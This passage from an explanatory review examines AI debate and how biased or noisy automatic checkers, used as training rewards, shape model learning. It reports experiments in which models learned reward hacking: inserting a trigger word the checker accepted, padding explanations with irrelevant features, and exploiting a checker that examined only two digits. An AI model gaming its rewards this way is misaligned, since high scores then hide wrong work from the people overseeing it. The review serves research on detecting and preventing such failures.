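As in other pairwise comparisons, general leniency cancels out when the debaters have to defend opposite answers. Every answer also has an opponent, so a wrong answer can't pass just because a critic stayed silent. But when most claims are correct, debating all of them gives the judge more cases and can lead to many false rejections. If each of the 1,000 claims were debated and the judge erred 12% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' human judges did, it would reject 114 correct claims and pass 6 wrong ones. Checker A with its judge rejected 76 correct claims and passed about 10 wrong ones, with fewer than half as many cases to judge. In the format used by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the solution, so the judge can accept everything and leniency can affect the verdicts again.

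Debate alone doesn't cancel length and position effects. Word limits control length but don't prevent padding or jargon within the limit. Swapping the order of the debaters works when the judge is a model, because it can judge the same transcript twice with no memory of the first time, but a person can't do this. If the debaters take turns, rearranging the transcript also leaves the second speaker still replying to the first. Kenton and colleagues instead generated a new debate for the reverse order.

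A judge can't weigh evidence that neither side presents. In Khan and colleagues' debates, when people chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages, which happened in 67% of these cases. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question, but the judge never saw it.

Using two copies of one model as debaters prevents a judge's self-preference from favouring either side, because the same model writes both arguments. This setup probably makes omissions worse, since the two copies are likely to overlook the same points.

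## Training a model on a biased checker's verdicts

When a checker's verdict is used as a reward in training, it takes effect without review, unlike a critique that a judge can overrule. The checker's bias then influences which answers the model learns to give.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. In the version known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic checker, which may be a set of tests, a rule that compares answers with a key, or another language model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a widely used procedure that repeats four steps:

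1. The model writes several answers to one problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25. Before any division, each accepted answer gets +0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

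### Why random errors weaken the signal

The Youden index (J) is 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts wrong and correct answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong one earns the false acceptance rate. The difference is J. If θ is the share of correct answers, the average reward is the false acceptance rate plus θ × J. Subtracting this average leaves

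correct answer: J × (1 − θ)

wrong answer: −J × θ

A perfect checker would give 1 − θ and −θ, so random errors multiply the whole signal by J.

Checker A gives correct answers an average reward of 0.6 and wrong answers 0.1, while Checker B gives 0.9 and 0.4. J is 0.5 for both, so this theory doesn't distinguish them. Real checkers can resemble either one. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones (J = 0.50). Another accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (J = 0.59).

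Rad and colleagues predict that a model will eventually learn just as much from a noisy checker as from a perfect one if J is positive, but that it will need roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. At zero it should stop improving, and below zero it should get worse. They tested this by randomly reversing the verdicts of tests on Python programs. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The results are averages over five runs:

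| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

At the same J of 0.3, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may explain part of this, because it strengthens the signal when most of those rewards are the same. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, a strict checker that makes only false rejections accepts about 4% of its answers, while a lenient one that makes only false acceptances accepts about 74%. With groups of eight, as in this experiment, the strict checker's signal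 is about a quarter stronger. On a problem that the model solves 87% of the time, the lenient checker's signal is stronger by the same amount.

False acceptances may not always do more harm than false rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more damage on school mathematics problems.

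### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that the model can't influence when the checker makes a mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question or answer, such as the answer's format. *Checking the Checkers* further separates false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger from systematic errors that it can't.

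Models can often learn despite many random errors in their rewards. In one study from the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

Results from Qwen models also need some caution. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from completely random rewards, although the theory predicts no learning. It may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

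A wrong answer key causes systematic errors that are hard to exploit, because each error is tied to a particular question, so no single habit earns rewards across all of them. Researchers tested this kind of error by replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

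The damage can be much greater when the model can learn to trigger a false acceptance. In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The word tended to appear with a method that gave wrong answers, so training reinforced both. With another word that tended to appear with a sound method, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

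A lower false acceptance rate at the start didn't guarantee a more accurate model at the end. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the correct number. When it accepted near misses only above the number, or only below it, it made fewer false acceptances at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the model's final accuracy was worse. The one-sided rule probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

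Systematic false rejections did less harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so J was initially close to zero. The models still learned to get around the rule, with Qwen switching to Chinese, and then improved at arithmetic. They could do this only because some correct answers could still pass, and a model can't learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer on it.

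Language-model judges sometimes approve empty or contentless outputs, and some models trained on such judges' verdicts have ended up producing little else.

### Optimistic and pessimistic checkers

In November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues compared more realistic checkers on a task where a program could calculate the true score of every answer. A model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each case had ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There were 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every smallest set of features that settled a decision whatever the values of the others. An explanation scored well if it cited such a set and few irrelevant features.

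The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or a flawed checker's score as the reward. They call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average, and pessimistic if it scores them too low. Because the scores are graded, the errors don't convert directly into false acceptance and false rejection rates.

The table shows the true score on 96 cases from policies excluded from training. The score before this training was 0.731. Where an entry has two values, they come from two separate runs.

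| What the checker does | Lean | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the exact score | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether a needed feature is missing | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Treats some different features as the same | Slightly optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
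| Uses a policy with one rule missing | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | Slightly pessimistic | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.641 |

The checker that tested only whether the cited features settled the decision didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to add them. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 in the run where the true score fell to 0.667. The checker that tested only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

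The pessimistic checkers didn't lead to padding. Arunkumar and colleagues describe these checkers' effect as dilution, meaning that the errors weakened the useful signal. But when a pessimistic checker misread features at least 15% of the time, the model ended below its starting score, which was about as bad as the result with padding.

The size of the bias doesn't predict the harm either. The checker with the missing rule ended up scoring explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, but did no clear harm. If a checker scores every answer too low by the same amount, subtracting the group's average score removes the error.

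The measure that best predicted the outcome was selection error, which is how often the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Researchers can estimate it before training by writing explanations with known faults. It was 0.504 for the checker that looked only at the decision, no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the one that first led to padding. Across 13 runs, the final true score fell short of the exact checker's result by roughly

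k × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal

where k is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a usable signal in 60% of steps, the expected loss is 0.22 for an optimistic checker and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an optimistic checker can reward a trick the model is able to learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

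They fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and its exact numbers didn't hold up. When they repeated the experiment with different software and two small models, the checker that had first led to padding did damage in all ten runs, and clear damage in seven. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for the same selection error, by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.3, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

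The experiment used small models and a narrow task. The result for the language-model judge comes from one run with one judge, so it isn't evidence that such judges are generally safe to train on.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

False acceptances don't always damage the model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the existing errors of a test suite instead of planting new ones. MBPP, one of the exercise sets that Jin and Chen used, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version adds about 100 tests per task.

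Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, with five runs on the original tests and five on the extra ones. Before collecting the results, Zhang chose the main comparison and set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 percentage points.

After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75. Both groups had improved. The comparison slightly favoured the extra tests because the held-out tasks were scored with tests of the same kind as those.

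About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. Some of the tests' verdicts were mistaken, but a review of all 2,821 disputed programs found that about half were wrong.

Zhang's evidence suggests that the original tests mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making. The untrained model produced many of the same wrong outputs, and the wrong programs showed no sign of a shared trick. When correct and wrong programs for the same task both passed, they earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the wrong ones.

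Two other small models gave similar results, but a larger model, or one trained for much longer, could still learn an exploit. Scores on held-out tasks with leaky tests also improved 1.6 points less with the original tests. Zhang found this gap in an exploratory analysis, and five tasks accounted for most of it.

### Error rates that change during training

A checker's false acceptance rate is measured on the wrong answers a model currently gives, and training changes those answers. When the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. Even without such a loophole, a fixed checker may accept a larger share of wrong answers as the model improves, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch.

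The reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. If a checker accepts 40% of answers and a quarter of those are wrong, 30% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60% but three fifths of those are wrong, only 24% are correct.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't show whether a checker accepts wrong answers. If two answer keys agree on every answer the checker rejects but disagree on some that it accepts, the checker gives the same rewards whichever key is right, so the training records look the same. Detecting these errors requires separate information about which accepted answers are correct.

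In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B on the verdicts of a checker that they had deliberately made easy to exploit. The model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right only for those two. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In another version, the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to discourage wrong ones. In that version, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. This correction assumes that the audits are accurate, and the theory behind it assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

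Occasionally using an accurate checker also helped in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Using one every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing collapse required using one every second step.

Another approach is to learn only from rejections. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B look for errors in their own mathematics answers. The models accepted 87.5% and 91.2% of the wrong answers, but 96% to 97% of their rejections were right. The published figures imply a d′ of about 1.4 to 1.5, close to that of Checkers A and B. But because the models' thresholds were so lenient, J was only about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for A and B.

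The method makes rejected answers less likely and gives accepted ones no direct reward. It skips any group in which the checker rejected every answer, because such a group contains no better answer for the model to move towards.

The method worked best with ordinary program tests, which rejected most wrong programs. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 50.5% of one set of programming problems within 16 attempts, compared with 43.8% after standard training, but it solved only 26.9% on the first attempt, compared with 37.2%.

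When the models checked their own mathematics answers, the method made little difference. Within 16 attempts, the smaller model solved 75.3% of the problems, compared with 74.4% after standard training, and the larger one solved 76.5%, compared with 77.0%. The models flagged too few of their mistakes to learn much from them.
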